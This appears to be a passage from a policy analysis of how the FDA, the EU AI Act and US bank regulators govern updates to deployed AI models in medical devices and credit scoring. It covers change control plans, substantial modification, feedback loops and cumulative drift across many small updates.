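Most companies have not used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of the plans, public documents included all four recommended elements: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. The other plans may be more complete than they appear, because companies can leave trade secrets out of public documents.

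Of the plans that included a way to notify users, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and 33% used a notice in the software. A nurse who has worked with an alarm for two years may not reread its instructions after an update.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suggest that unidentified barriers remain. One explanation is that the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024, when nearly two of the three years had passed. If this is the main reason, uptake should rise among newer devices.

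Companies may also find the plans too restrictive. McCarty (2024), in *Industry dismayed by limits in FDA's draft guidance for PCCPs*, reported complaints about a related draft that covered all types of device. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes, but a developer may not know what the next improvement will be. Some companies may also have proposed plans and then withdrawn them, because the FDA can authorise a device without a plan if it and the company cannot agree on one.

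Companies must make a new submission to add a plan to an existing device, but this is a weaker explanation because every device in the study had just gone through some form of authorisation. However, the FDA considers one route, the special 510(k), better suited to revising a plan than to introducing one. Inexperience does not seem to be the main obstacle either, as the researchers found the process generally accessible to companies with different levels of experience.

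Many companies may not need a plan. The plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise require a new submission, so a company that intends to leave its model alone, or make only minor changes, gains nothing from one. The 5.4% figure therefore does not show how many companies wanted to retrain their models but decided against a plan. Researchers would have to ask the companies to find out.

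Because there are few plans, there is also little experience with devices that keep learning. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, confirms that a plan can cover continuous learning, and the agency suggests setting clear limits on automatic updates. But Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were locked, and there is no clear public evidence that the FDA has since authorised one that learns continuously. Fibresolve, for example, is locked, and its maker updates it in separate steps.

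### The EU's rules on modification and feedback

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Before a company can sell such a system, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the company does this assessment itself.

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change made after release is a substantial modification if the company did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, it exempts changes that the company determined in advance and described in its technical documentation.

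This exemption resembles a PCCP, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A credit-scoring company might write that it will retrain its model every month and release the result if the AUC stays above 0.75. The model could pass this test even if all its predicted odds of default doubled and a lender using it refused many more people. It is not yet clear whether such a vague plan would be acceptable. The EU's medical device law has no directly equivalent concept, so makers of medical AI may also have to judge the same update under two different tests.

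Unlike the FDA's plans, the AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to address any loops that remain. This duty is useful but may be hard to enforce. A lender, for example, cannot tell from its ordinary records how much its interest rates contributed to defaults, and the Act does not require it to vary rates at random or keep a control group to find out.

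It is also unclear whether the duty covers a locked model that people refit once a year. Such a model does not learn while in use, but the refit can use outcomes that the previous version influenced. If "continue to learn" means only automatic updates, the duty would not cover most of the lending and hospital loops described earlier.

Article 72 of the Act also requires post-market monitoring. The company has to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This monitoring could reveal drift in a model that nobody has changed.

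### When the European rules will apply

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives its formal name, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and the date it took effect, 27 July 2026. The new dates are:

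| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. A company that follows these standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Timeline Shifts*, the Commission also published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. The Act also calls for guidelines on substantial modification, which would be more helpful to a company deciding whether it can release an update.

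Under a further exemption in Article 111(2), the rules generally apply to systems already on the market when they take effect only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. A company with an older model therefore has a reason to keep each update small, or to describe it as small. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the scope of this exemption.

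### Guidance for US banks

US bank regulators let banks decide on most model updates. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice for validating and monitoring models. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, then decides how often to revalidate it based partly on how much and how often the model changes. If the model's performance moves too far from what the bank expected, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it.

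The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. It also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models.

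Even a bank that follows the guidance closely may overlook some effects on applicants. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so their main concern is losses to the bank. Their definition of a model also excludes simple calculations and fixed rules. When the lender in the earlier example tightened its threshold, it refused many more people without changing anything the regulators would call a model. But the guidance also discusses how banks use their models, so a careful bank might review the threshold anyway.

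### When small changes add up

A company could make many small updates, each of them allowed, and end up with a very different system. The rules differ in how likely they are to catch this:

| Rules | What each update is compared with | Would they catch the combined change? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | The original and the previous version | Yes, if the tests measure what changed |
| EU AI Act | The Act's requirements and the intended purpose | Only if the system stops complying or its purpose changes |
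| US bank guidance | The bank's own expectations | Only if the bank looks for it |

Suppose the company with the intensive-care alarm makes five updates, and each lowers the share of unstable patients detected (the sensitivity) by two percentage points. If the company compares each version only with the previous one, every update is within the three-point margin, even though sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% overall. If it also compares each version with the original, the second update fails because its sensitivity of 86% is below the 87% limit. The FDA recommends both comparisons.

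Comparing an update with the original detects changes only in what the company measures. Suppose each update changes the software's answer for a random 2% of patients. After ten updates, about 17% of patients would get a different answer than the original would have given. The overall sensitivity and false-alarm rate could still be the same if the new mistakes balanced the corrections. Subgroup results might reveal some of these changes, but Fibresolve's subgroup results only had to match those of the previous version. If its maker used the same rule for every later update, results for a subgroup could decline a little each time.

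The impact assessment is supposed to cover the combined effect of all the planned changes, but the company writes it before making any of them. A plan may also list retraining as a single change that the company can repeat for years, and the effect of twenty rounds is hard to predict.

The baseline can also move. When a company seeks a new authorisation for some other change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates made under the plan but does not intend to review their adequacy again. Once the FDA clears the updated device, that version can serve as the comparison for later 510(k) submissions. If an alarm had slipped from 90% to 88%, then 88% could become the new baseline, and a three-point margin would allow 85%. This is a risk, but companies cannot count on it, because the FDA would see the current figures and could refuse.

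Changes too minor to require a submission do not belong in a plan. In its 2017 general guidance on device changes, the FDA tells companies to judge the combined effect of such changes against the most recently cleared version. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the company to notice when the combined effect has become significant.

The EU's definition of substantial modification is weaker on cumulative change because it applies to one change at a time. If each update leaves the system compliant and its purpose the same, none of them requires a new assessment. Post-market monitoring should reveal a system that no longer meets the requirements. But over many updates, a credit model could come to refuse quite different people while remaining accurate enough to comply.

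The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider the aggregate risk of several models, such as those that rely on the same data, but it does not mention the combined effect of successive versions of one model. If each monthly refit lowered approvals by one percentage point, the lender in the earlier example would go from approving 92% of applicants to 80% in a year. The single change of threshold caused the same fall, but a bank that lets small refits skip full validation might never discuss the gradual one.

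### Slow corrections and weak evidence

The argument against tight control is that people keep using a faulty version while the company waits for approval. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. In Kopanitsa's study of four clinical systems, calibration worsened within six months of launch. A correction that took six months to approve would be based on data at least six months old by the time it reached patients.

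Leaving a device unchanged is not necessarily safer than updating it. These approval rules apply mainly to changes the company makes, so a locked model needs no new submission when the patients or equipment around it change, as happened with the breast-cancer screening system. If each update requires a lengthy review and doing nothing requires none, some companies will put off updates that patients need.

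A fixed pass mark can even block an improvement. Suppose the intensive-care alarm detected 90% of unstable patients when the FDA authorised it, but now detects only 82% because the hospital's patients have changed. A retrained version detects 86%. If the pass mark is still 87%, the update fails and the hospital keeps the worse model, at least until the FDA reviews a new submission. The company could avoid this by comparing both versions on the same current patients.

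One argument against advance permission is that matching the original device's performance does not show that an update helps patients, because very few authorised AI devices have been tested for this in trials. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices, of which 60 had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Updates did not necessarily cause them, but the early recalls suggest that some devices had problems the original tests missed.

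Tests a company runs under its plan may also miss the feedback loops in medical data. The FDA asks how newer data will complement or replace older data, so that performance reflects current patients and care. But in the simulations by Adam and colleagues, replacing old data was one of the worst options when doctors had acted on the model's mistakes. In its detailed questions about new data, the FDA does not directly ask whether the device influenced the outcomes, although a general question about bias could cover this.

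Advance permission is easier to justify for recalibration than for retraining on patients whom the device helped to treat. A company that recalibrates its predictions can check them against outcomes within months and reverse the change if it was wrong. Retraining on those patients is riskier, because the company's own test data may contain the same error as the training data. For this retraining, the regulator could require data from patients whose doctors had not seen the predictions.

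A plan could also limit the total change. For example, the FDA could require a new submission once more than 5% of current patients would get a different answer than the authorised version would have given. If each update changed a random 2% of answers, the company could release two updates on its own but would need a review before the third.
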